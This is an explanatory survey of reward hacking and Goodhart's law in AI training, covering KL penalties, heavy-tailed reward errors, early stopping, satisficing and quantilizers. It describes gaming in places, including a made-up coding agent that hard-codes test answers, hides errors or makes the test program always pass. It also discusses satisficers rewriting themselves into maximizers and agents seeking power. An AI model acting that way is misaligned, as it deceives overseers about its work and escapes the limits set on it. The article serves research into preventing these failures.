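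The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, so true value may rise too. They think the danger is greater when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Capping the reward would rule out this problem but can cause others. For example, if designers cap a stock-trading agent's rewards and losses, the agent has no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it passes the cap.

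Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores were also approximately normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's were heavy-tailed. They then searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. Giving the best string they found as the answer 1 percent of the time would have increased the KL divergence by over 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The tests therefore found little potential for catastrophic Goodhart in these models, although a stronger search might have found more.

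*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the density ratio instead of its logarithm. At order 2, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. In the two exploiting policies above, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 as the exploit becomes more extreme, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy score for a broad class of tails heavier than exponential.

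They reach a similar conclusion for best-of-N, which makes any answer at most N times as likely as before. Quantilizers rely on a similar cap. Under the same conditions on the tail, the average proxy score of best-of-N grows only as a power of log N. These theorems limit the proxy score but not the loss of true value. In the table, keeping the top millionth raises no option's probability more than a million-fold, but nearly all the earlier gain in true value is lost.

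Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for the true objective. Real reward models tend to have light tails, so the researchers created heavy ones by raising the small model's scores to powers of up to 10. With the KL penalty, higher training scores then did not reliably come with higher scores from the stronger model. The two scores rose together more consistently with higher-order Rényi penalties. These results support the idea that heavy tails can make a KL penalty inadequate, but they don't show that this causes problems in ordinary RLHF.

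### When the error depends on the true value

OpenAI researchers have measured true scores that fall as optimization against a reward model continues. If reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, harder selection should keep raising true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the fall is that the errors depend on true value.

Strict selection can fail even when errors have no heavy tails and no bias. In one example, true value is standard normal. The proxy has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for mediocre options, those with a true value between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. A score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an option with a true value of 10. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore mediocre, and strict selection can't raise the average true value above 1. If errors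 were large only among bad options, the top scorers would be bad.

Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze such a case, using a model in which true value cannot be negative and options with lower true value tend to have larger errors. As selection gets stricter, expected true value falls toward zero, the worst possible result. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which true value falls without limit. The error in their case averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so a designer who checked only the size of the errors would miss the problem.

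Such dependence is common when the proxy and the true objective compete for the same limited resource. The boat in CoastRunners could not circle in the lagoon and also finish the race, so scoring the most points required giving up the true objective. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimizing a measure with finitely many dimensions must under-invest in the aspects of quality that the measure leaves out.

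David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which help to sort these cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes them:

- **Regressional:** the proxy is an imperfect but honest signal, as in the normal model. The remedy is to discount high scores (by half, in that model), and more selection still helps.
- **Extremal:** optimization leaves the range in which the proxy and the true objective go together, as it did on the highway on-ramps. This is the mechanism that the argument for weaker optimization describes.
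- **Causal:** the proxy and true value correlate without one producing the other. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model learns to favor length, but selecting for length doesn't make answers better.
- **Adversarial:** an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Heavy-tailed independent error falls between the regressional and extremal kinds. It is still only noise, but the highest proxy scores should be discounted almost entirely.

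True value may also fall before it rises. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that under best-of-N the average true value changes direction at most once as N grows. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a weaker optimizer can do worse than a stronger one.

Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 80th and 98th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. The average value is then 0.18 for a single sample, 0.71 for best-of-10, about 0.03 for best-of-300 and almost 1 for best-of-100,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-N if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without such an assumption, a developer who sees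 true value start to fall can't conclude that it will keep falling.

### Why unhackable proxies are so rare

A proxy is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Such a proxy would be safe under any amount of optimization, but Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are available, the only nontrivial unhackable proxies rank them exactly as the true reward does.

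A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times how often the policy does so, with later steps counting for less. We can therefore treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function as a direction in the same space. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, then from any point that is not on the boundary of the set of possible policies, a small step can raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

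Such a step, which raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, exists in any region of policies that has some volume, however small. Skalse and colleagues show that it therefore doesn't help to consider only policies with nearly the highest possible proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones. Restricting the choice to a finite set of policies can help, because a finite set has no volume.

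*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem about finite sets. Skalse and colleagues required only that at least two policies have different frequencies, but the policies' frequencies must also not all lie on one line. If they do, any two non-trivial reward functions rank the policies either in the same order or in reverse.

The same paper extends the analysis to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. The reward may be correct, but the model predicts the wrong consequences, as with Feldt's aircraft brakes. On large sets of policies, such a model almost always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Unlike with rewards, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a useful model without such reversals exists. Planning over a short enough horizon does help, because it keeps the possible error within a chosen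 tolerance.

Hackability is only weak evidence that optimizing a proxy will do harm, though. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition also counts behaviors with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimizer would be unlikely to find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that one cannot tell from the existence of a reversed pair whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful. To find out how often optimization does harm, one has to examine the policies it passes through.

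### When training should stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the same geometry to trace the path a policy takes during training. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and training moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise at first. When the path hits a face of the solid, it bends and follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and the true reward can then fall.

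Suppose, in a made-up two-dimensional example, that the proxy increases fastest due east and the true reward increases fastest 60 degrees north of east. Moving east increases both. If the path then meets a wall running southeast, each unit of distance southeast along the wall still adds 0.71 to the proxy but subtracts 0.26 from the true reward. If the true reward had instead increased fastest 30 degrees north of east, each unit along the wall would have added 0.26 to it.

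As training continues, the path turns further from the proxy's direction, so each unit of movement gains less proxy reward and is more likely to lower the true reward. The true reward falls once no changes that improve both rewards remain, because further proxy gains then reduce it. This can happen even without rare options that have unusually large errors.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small generated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They then blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at various angles from the true reward, and computed policies under increasing optimization pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. In the rest, full optimization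 did no worse than stopping earlier. Drops were less likely when the angle was small, and less severe for agents that gave little weight to future reward. Because the tasks were randomly generated, the overall rate is not an estimate for proxies that people design or for large neural networks.

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. Suppose the designers know that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy. If the path runs at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward could be falling only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which means that the proxy gain per unit of distance, as a share of its maximum, is below sin θ. So training should stop when the gain drops below that level. In the example, if θ is 60 degrees, the level is 0.87, and training stops at the wall, where the gain is 0.71. If θ is 30 degrees, the level is 0.5, and training continues.

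In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up, on average, between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the type and size of environment. The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any true reward within θ could fall, even if most would still rise. If the true reward in the example had pointed 60 degrees south of east, sliding along the wall would have gained 0.97 per unit of distance, and stopping would have given up that gain. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

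The guarantee also depends on knowing θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with an expensive but accurate measure, such as expert judgment. If the real angle is larger than the designers think, the trained policy can in the worst case lose as much true reward as it would with no stopping rule. They also derive an alternative that has no stopping point and instead seeks the policy with the best worst-case result over all true rewards within θ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar approach, training against a set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. Both methods fully optimize a more cautious objective instead of optimizing the proxy less strongly, but they still need a reliable limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

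## Satisficing: accepting any option that is good enough

Stopping training early and optimizing a more cautious objective both require an estimate of how wrong the proxy is. Satisficing seems to require less information. The designers decide what score is good enough, and the system stops searching once it finds an option that scores at least that high.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1955 and developed it in 1956 to describe how people make decisions. Economists at the time assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected utility (the average of how much they value the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). Simon saw no evidence that anyone does these calculations in complex situations. He proposed that people search until an option meets their aspiration level, which is the least they would accept. Someone buying a house might have separate levels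 for price, size and location, and never combine them into one score. If no house meets them all, the buyer can relax one and keep looking.

How well satisficing works depends on the situation, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022). Under risk, where the decision-maker knows all the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, satisficing usually does worse than calculating the best option. It can do better than more complex strategies under uncertainty, where nobody can list everything that might happen, even for something as simple as a picnic. It can also do better in problems such as chess, which have clear rules but far too many possibilities to calculate.

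Choosing with a flawed proxy can fall under either heading. If the designers know that true value and error are independent and normally distributed, the option with the highest score is the best choice, and a satisficer would only lose value. But designers usually don't know which exploits exist, so their problem is more like the picnic. Even so, the success of simple rules under uncertainty doesn't show that they prevent gaming. Simon's decision-makers stop because they can't find or recognize the best option, but a designer who fears gaming would want the system to stop even if it had unlimited time and computing power to search.

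In *How to think about satisficing*, the philosopher Chris Tucker (2016) distinguishes two motives for knowingly turning down a better option. A satisficer in his strict sense wants a certain amount of something good and isn't aiming for more. A "motivated submaximizer" wants as much as possible but accepts less because something else counts against the better option, such as another person's rights. Tucker finds several plausible justifications for motivated submaximization. He knows of no good argument for strict satisficing, but he also rejects the three main objections to it.

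A designer who distrusts a proxy is much closer to a motivated submaximizer. They would accept a higher score if they knew it reflected true value, and they turn it down only because it might come from an exploit. But the system they build is a satisficer in the strict sense. Its rule includes the threshold but not the reason for it, so it does not favor a legitimate option over an exploit that also meets the threshold.

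### What the threshold leaves open

A satisficer may choose any option y whose proxy score U(y) is at least a threshold t. This rule defines a set of acceptable options but doesn't determine which one the satisficer takes.

In the made-up example below, a coding agent has to repair a program. The proxy is the percentage of tests that the program passes, and the threshold is 90.

| Option, in the order the agent finds them | Proxy score | True value |
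|---|---|---|
| Fix the most common error | 70 | 60 |
| Hard-code the answers that the tests expect | 92 | 10 |
| Fix the underlying fault | 95 | 95 |
| Hide error messages so that failures go unnoticed | 97 | −20 |
| Make the test program always report success | 100 | −50 |

A satisficer that takes the first acceptable option hard-codes the answers. One that chooses at random among the four acceptable options may well hide the error messages, and its choice has an average true value of about 9. A third runs a maximizer and checks that the result meets the threshold, so it tampers with the test program. All three accept only options that meet the threshold, yet they can end up with three different exploits. The threshold also excludes the partial fix, which has a true value of 60.

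Changing the threshold helps only by luck. At a threshold of 94, the first acceptable option is the real repair, but a random choice among the acceptable options is an exploit two times in three. At 98, only the worst exploit passes. At 60, the agent that takes the first acceptable option makes the partial fix, while the one that runs a maximizer still tampers with the test program. A threshold excludes only the options that score below it, so it cannot exclude the highest-scoring exploit without excluding every other option too.

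The threshold also doesn't determine the selection pressure. Suppose that one in ten of a model's ordinary answers passes. If a satisficer draws answers from the model until one passes, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the model's ordinary distribution is 2.3 nats. If it instead runs a powerful search that always returns the same exploit, which the model would have produced once in a million answers, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats. Quantilization specifies how to choose an answer as well as which answers are acceptable.

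### Whether satisficers turn into maximizers

A capable satisficer may also have the option of ceasing to be one. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a target. With a target of nine paperclips, for example, it is content when it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. His argument runs roughly as follows:

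1. The satisficer accepts any action that brings its expected utility up to the target.
2. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Having a maximizer pursue the goal therefore gives at least as much expected utility as having a satisficer pursue it.
3. So if the satisficer has any plan that reaches the target, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer, which could carry out the same plan.
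4. If the plan is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is the simpler course.

Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find a very reliable way to ban this move. He allows one exception to the second step, since other agents might penalize maximizers.

One of several objections from readers of the post was that a satisficer that can already reach its target has no reason to become a maximizer. This is right, so the title of Armstrong's post is too strong. But such an agent has no reason to avoid becoming one either. Rewriting itself is one more acceptable option, like the exploits in the table, and the threshold rule doesn't determine whether the agent will choose it.

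Another reader offered a case in which the satisficer does have to become a maximizer to reach its target. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises her expected total to 9, exactly her target. An agent that commits to a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself, but in this game it would behave just like a maximizer.

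Some readers preferred to cap the utility, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add no utility. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips is worth ten paperclips on average, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it, but with the cap the same gamble is worth almost nothing. However, an agent with capped utility is still a maximizer, and Armstrong points out that it might obsessively recount its paperclips to become more certain that it has enough.

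Armstrong's argument applies only to agents that can rewrite themselves or build other agents. If a developer uses a threshold to choose among a language model's finished answers, the selection rule can't turn into a different one. The concern is more serious for agents that can write and run programs. One reader thought the more likely danger was that a satisficer would build a maximizer to gather resources for it, and that the maximizer might keep gathering them after the satisficer had reached its target. Armstrong shows that the rule permits such actions but doesn't estimate how often an agent would take them.

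### Whether satisficers seek power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives another reason to doubt that satisficing is safe. Earlier work had shown that in certain environments, the best policy for most reward functions is to seek power, meaning to keep many options open, for instance by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli prove a theorem that extends this result to agents that don't maximize.

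In the paper's simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer survives in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes require survival. The satisficer chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3. It always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both worth at least 3, so it survives half the time. Survival is therefore at least as likely as death in all six cases, and more likely in two.

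The theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger set that contains n copies of it, as the two fruits contain two copies of the single death. For any assignment of utilities to outcomes, the ways of shuffling those utilities that make the agent favor the larger set outnumber those that make it favor the smaller set by at least n to one. This holds for maximizing or minimizing utility, satisficing, and taking the best of k random options. It also holds for quantilizing if the base distribution is uniform, but a base distribution of human actions would not be uniform.

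The theorem covers so many rules that it shows little about satisficing in particular. Averaged over the six cases, the maximizer and the satisficer both survive two-thirds of the time, and so does an agent that ignores utility and picks an outcome at random. In individual cases, the satisficer's tendency to survive is often weaker than the maximizer's, since the satisficer is certain to survive in two cases and the maximizer in four.

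The result also depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable outcomes. If it considers death first and accepts it whenever it is good enough, it dies in four of the six cases. The theorem doesn't cover this satisficer, because its choices depend on the order in which it considers outcomes as well as on their utilities. Similarly, designers might make an agent safer by having it consider shutting down first and accept that whenever it meets the threshold.

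Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove people will build power-seeking AI. The theorem counts possible goals, and designers don't pick goals at random. An agent must also be capable enough to reach the larger set of outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so no reward of the kind they consider could make it pursue the options outside. They expect such limits on capability to offer less protection as RL improves, because better training methods can steer an agent toward a wider range of outcomes.

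### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads a project called SatisfIA, which tries to narrow the choices that a threshold leaves open. Its agents aim for an expected total that equals a target, called an aspiration, or falls within a range. An agent that must collect at least ten apples could still collect as many as possible, but one that must average ten could not.

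Hitting an average is not safe in itself. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024) gives the example of an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial climate, with global mean temperature as the metric. The agent could achieve the right average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's basic algorithm is meant to avoid such extremes. It requires a model of the world with finitely many situations, none of which can occur twice, and works as follows:

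1. For every situation and every action, compute the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still achieve.
2. Give each available action its own target, as close to the current target as the action's range allows.
3. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current target, and one whose target is no lower.
4. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets equal the current target.
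5. See what happens, then set a new target. Its position within the new situation's range is the same as the position of the chosen action's target within that action's range.

A companion post, *Aspiration-based designs: Formal framework, basic algorithm*, illustrates this with a shopping trip and a target of 2.5 apples. The agent can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which arrives in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose its two candidate actions are staying at home and walking. Staying at home yields zero apples and walking yields between three and six, so walking gets a target of 3. The agent walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack if it walks, so it gets 2.5 apples on average.

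Now suppose that the candidates are staying at home and taking public transport. Public transport yields between two and four apples on average, so its target can be exactly 2.5, a quarter of the way up that range, and the agent always takes it. If the agent reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from three to six, or 3.75, so it buys two packs with a probability of 1/4 and one pack otherwise. Counting days when it arrives too late, it again averages 2.5 apples. The post proves that the algorithm always hits its target on average if the target is feasible and the world model is correct.

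Designers still have to decide how the agent picks its two candidate actions, and they can use this freedom to make it safer, but simple criteria don't always work. In another example from SatisfIA, an agent has a week to end up with 14 apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. One criterion, meant to avoid extremes, keeps the target near the middle of what is still feasible, but it makes the agent harvest the maximum on each of the first two days. Under another, meant to keep daily changes in the stock moderate, the agent harvests nothing for four days and then has to harvest the maximum on the last two. Both criteria fail because they take only the next step into account.

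Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several metrics at once, so that an agent could, for example, be asked to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. They also suggest criteria that take later consequences into account. One favors actions close to a default policy, which the agent might learn from people. Another avoids situations in which the agent could make its environment very unpredictable. They advise against strictly minimizing any such measure, since that could bring back the problems of optimization, and prefer that the agent choose at random with a bias toward safer actions. Their experiments measure only how the amount of computation grows with the number of metrics.

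The project has also tried to train such agents with RL. *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* (2023), from a two-month internship with Heitzig, reports tests of several variants of DQN in small environments. One variant has a setting that ranges from always taking the action with the lowest estimated value to always taking the one with the highest. The return rose linearly with this setting in a simple gambling task but nonlinearly in a boat-racing task, so designers couldn't know in advance which setting would produce the return they wanted.

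A second variant received a target return and rescaled it at each step, much like the algorithm above. It was unstable, and subtracting each reward from the target worked better. Ordinary DQN only needs to identify the best action, but rescaling needs accurate estimates of each action's value. In a revised version, rescaling took a million training steps to match subtraction in the gambling and boat-racing tasks, and it still did poorly in an empty grid. All these tests measured how closely the agents hit their targets, not whether they gamed them.

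Even an agent that hits its target could do so with an exploit. In the program-repair example, only the real repair fits a target range of 94 to 96, but only the hard-coded answers fit a range of 91 to 93. An agent with an aspiration has no incentive to seek extreme scores, which helps if exploits tend to have them. Armstrong's move is also less attractive to it, since it would overshoot its target if it became a maximizer. But it might still cause other agents to maximize something on its behalf, a problem outside the SatisfIA project's current scope.

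### Thresholds for language models' answers

Language models often have to meet several standards at once, like the house buyer in Simon's example, who has a separate aspiration level for each attribute. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. It works while the model generates text and doesn't change its weights.

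At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) and estimates the final score on each reward if the answer continued from there. It then calculates how much weight each threshold needs to be met, and draws the next token at random, with better odds for tokens that have higher probability under the original model and higher weighted scores. The method also penalizes KL divergence from the original model.

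A preliminary experiment supports the use of thresholds. The researchers had the language model Zephyr-7B-β write 20 answers to each prompt from a safety dataset, then scored the answers with a reward model for harmlessness, on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless, so pushing the score much higher would have gained little.

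The main experiments compared SITAlign with MOD, which maximizes a weighted mixture of the rewards. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of a baseline model, and the researchers counted how often it rated them at least as good. They set the threshold so that SITAlign would reach 50 percent on the secondary reward. With harmlessness as the secondary reward, SITAlign did 22.3 percent better than MOD on helpfulness. With humor as the secondary reward, it did about 10 percent better. It also did better than MOD in a third test, on the quality and faithfulness of summaries. MOD scored higher on the secondary rewards, as expected, since it keeps trying to raise them. When the researchers raised SITAlign's thresholds, the secondary scores improved slightly and then leveled off, while helpfulness declined.

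These results show that thresholds can be a good way to trade one reward against another, but not that they reduce gaming. GPT-4 judged only the qualities the reward models were meant to measure, and the experiments didn't vary the strength of optimization. Apart from the KL penalty, SITAlign still maximizes its main reward, so it tends to pick answers whose helpfulness the reward model overrates.

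The thresholds may be open to gaming too. The 90 percent figure comes from answers that Zephyr wrote without any selection for helpfulness. An optimizer that selects for helpfulness, subject to a harmlessness check, will favor helpful but harmful answers that the check wrongly lets through, so the share of harmless answers among those scoring above −12 could fall. Ofria's digital organisms got past a pass/fail test in a similar way. SITAlign's thresholds also apply to the average expected score at each step, so an individual answer can fall below them. The paper names reward overoptimization as a question for future research.

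## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the best options

Where a threshold leaves open which acceptable option a system takes, a quantilizer chooses at random. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* summarizes her results. A q-quantilizer needs a proxy score, a base distribution and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

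1. Rank the options by proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, keep options until together they make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
3. Pick one of the kept options at random, in proportion to its probability under the base distribution.

If the base distribution is what people would do and q is 0.1, the system picks from the best-scoring tenth of human behavior. At q = 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to things people might do.

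In one of MIRI's examples, an AI system tries to cure cancer. It could reduce cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common, and a flawed proxy might give this plan a high score. But people would hardly ever choose it, so a quantilizer with a moderate q would rarely choose it either.

### The guarantee

Write B(y) for an option's probability under the base distribution and Q(y) for its probability under the quantilizer. Its hidden cost c(y) is the amount by which the proxy score overstates its true value. Taylor's guarantee follows in three steps:

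1. The kept options have a total base probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q, and it gives all other options a probability of zero. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely: Q(y) ≤ B(y)/q.
2. If c(y) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality: Q(y)·c(y) ≤ B(y)·c(y)/q.
3. Adding up over all options gives a limit on the expected hidden cost: Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(y)·c(y).

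A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected hidden harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designers don't need to know which options are exploits, as long as ordinary behavior does little hidden harm on average.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. If a rule makes some option more than 1/q times as likely as before, and that option carries all the hidden cost, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base cost, which breaks the guarantee. A rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible set of costs must therefore cap every option at 1/q times its original probability. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score under this cap because it raises the best option's probability to the limit, then the next best option's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

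Both theorems assume that hidden effects can only be harmful. Step 2 fails if some options have hidden benefits, because a benefit counts as negative harm, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

The cap on density ratios also rules out policies that keep the KL penalty small while giving one-in-a-billion answers 1 percent of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats, far more than such a policy, but it would give those answers at most once in ten million times.

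### One exploit in 10,000 options

Suppose an exploit makes up 1 in 10,000 of the base distribution and has the highest proxy score. A quantilizer always keeps it, so the exploit's probability rises by the full factor of 1/q.

| Rule | Chance of the exploit in one choice | Expected exploits in 1,000 choices | Chance of at least one in 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
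| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

For a single choice, the 0.01-quantilizer is a hundredth as likely as the maximizer to produce an exploit. Over 1,000 independent choices, it still produces only a hundredth as many exploits on average, but it is almost certain to produce at least one. That may be acceptable if each exploit wastes an hour of someone's time, but not if one is enough to cause a disaster.

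The result also depends on how rare the exploit is. If it made up 1 in 50 of the base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer would pick it one time in five and a 0.01-quantilizer would pick it every time. Exploits may well be that common when they are easier to produce than real solutions, as with the empty list that GenProg returned instead of a sorted one.

### How small to make q

A smaller q raises both the proxy score and the possible hidden cost. In the made-up example below, the base distribution's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and its average hidden cost is 1.

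| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7 | 86 |
| 0.05 | 97.5 | 20 | 77.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1,000 | −900 |

The guarantee is best when q is about 0.14. If the average hidden cost were 50 instead of 1, no amount of selection would improve the guarantee, and the designers should imitate the base distribution.

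A designer who sees only the proxy score would see it improve all the way down the table. *Embedded Agency* objects that adjusting q can seem to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also points out that designers may not know how to estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept.

Jeremy Gillen (2023) tries to answer this in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, where "soft optimization" means deliberately limited optimization. He proposes measuring how reliable the proxy is on ordinary options and using that to set the amount of optimization. The simplest way is to hold back some data during training, test the proxy on it, and calculate an upper limit on the average error. Selection can then multiply that error by at most 1/q. The system chooses the distribution over options with the best worst-case value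 across all possible true objectives consistent with the error limit.

Such limits can be very loose. Gillen cites a theoretical limit of about 16 percent on the error of an image classifier whose actual error was about 1.8 percent. In the example above, overestimating the hidden cost ninefold would triple the best q, so the system would give up some performance unnecessarily.

Rare exploits also take a lot of testing to rule out. If the designers check n ordinary options and find no exploit, they can be 95 percent confident that the base rate of exploits is below about 3/n. To keep the chance of an exploit below 1 percent at q = 0.01, they need a base rate below 1 in 10,000. Establishing that would take about 30,000 checks without finding an exploit.

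A reader of Gillen's post raised the practical concern that developers will always be tempted to optimize slightly harder, because each small step does little damage. Gillen hopes that a q derived from theory will be less tempting to change than one set by hand, but he concedes that people will want to bypass the method's limits on capabilities.

### Best-of-N as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-N sampling makes no option more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample, because an option has to be among the N samples to be chosen. Steps 2 and 3 of Taylor's argument therefore hold with q = 1/N, which gives almost the same guarantee.

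In the example with one exploit in 10,000 options, best-of-100 picks the exploit 0.995 percent of the time, against 1 percent for the 0.01-quantilizer. But its proxy score is also lower. Its average choice scores higher than 99.0 percent of the base distribution, against 99.5 percent for the quantilizer. The optimality theorem implies that best-of-100 can't get a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer, since both have the same cap.

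Drawing more samples closes most of the gap. If a system draws 1,000 samples and picks one of the top ten at random, no option becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and the average choice scores higher than about 99.45 percent of that distribution. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, describes another method, which estimates the cutoff score from a batch of samples and then draws new ones until one passes. At q = 0.01 this takes about 100 draws per answer.

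Sampling becomes too slow when q is very small, say one in a billion. A developer would then have to train a model to act as a quantilizer directly, which a researcher at the research organization Forethought calls an open problem. For moderate values of q, a language model and a scoring function are enough to build a quantilizer. GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* is therefore too pessimistic about these values when it describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

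Gillen suggests a training objective whose best solution is a quantilizer. Answers above the cutoff get a reward of zero, answers below it get a very large penalty, and the model's KL divergence from the base distribution is subtracted from its training score. But a nearly optimal solution may exceed the quantilizer's cap on each answer's probability. Suppose an exploit has the top score and a base probability of one in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer gives it once in 10,000 answers. A trained model that gave it once in 100 answers, and otherwise matched the quantilizer, would be less than 0.04 nats below the best possible training score.

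### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilization depends strongly on how designers specify that distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe even though nobody has inspected the apples, but someone has to supply a heap of mostly good ones.

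One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* worried that a very capable system might generate thousands of minor variations on a dangerous action, so that they filled the top tenth of the list of options. Another commenter replied that the options come from a learned approximation of what trusted people would do. A quantilizer measures the top tenth by probability rather than by number of options, so the variations would have to share the small probability that people would take any of them. The reply would fail if the system being optimized could also influence this base distribution.

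A learned approximation of a trusted person's behavior can't confidently rule out every strange action the person would never take, so it gives some of them a small probability, and an optimizer can exploit them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyzes this problem in systems that maximize reward under a KL penalty for departing from such an imitator. Quantilization limits the damage because it makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the imitator. But if the imitator gives an exploit a probability of 1 in 10,000, the quantilizer behaves as in the table of exploits above, even if the real person would never choose that exploit.

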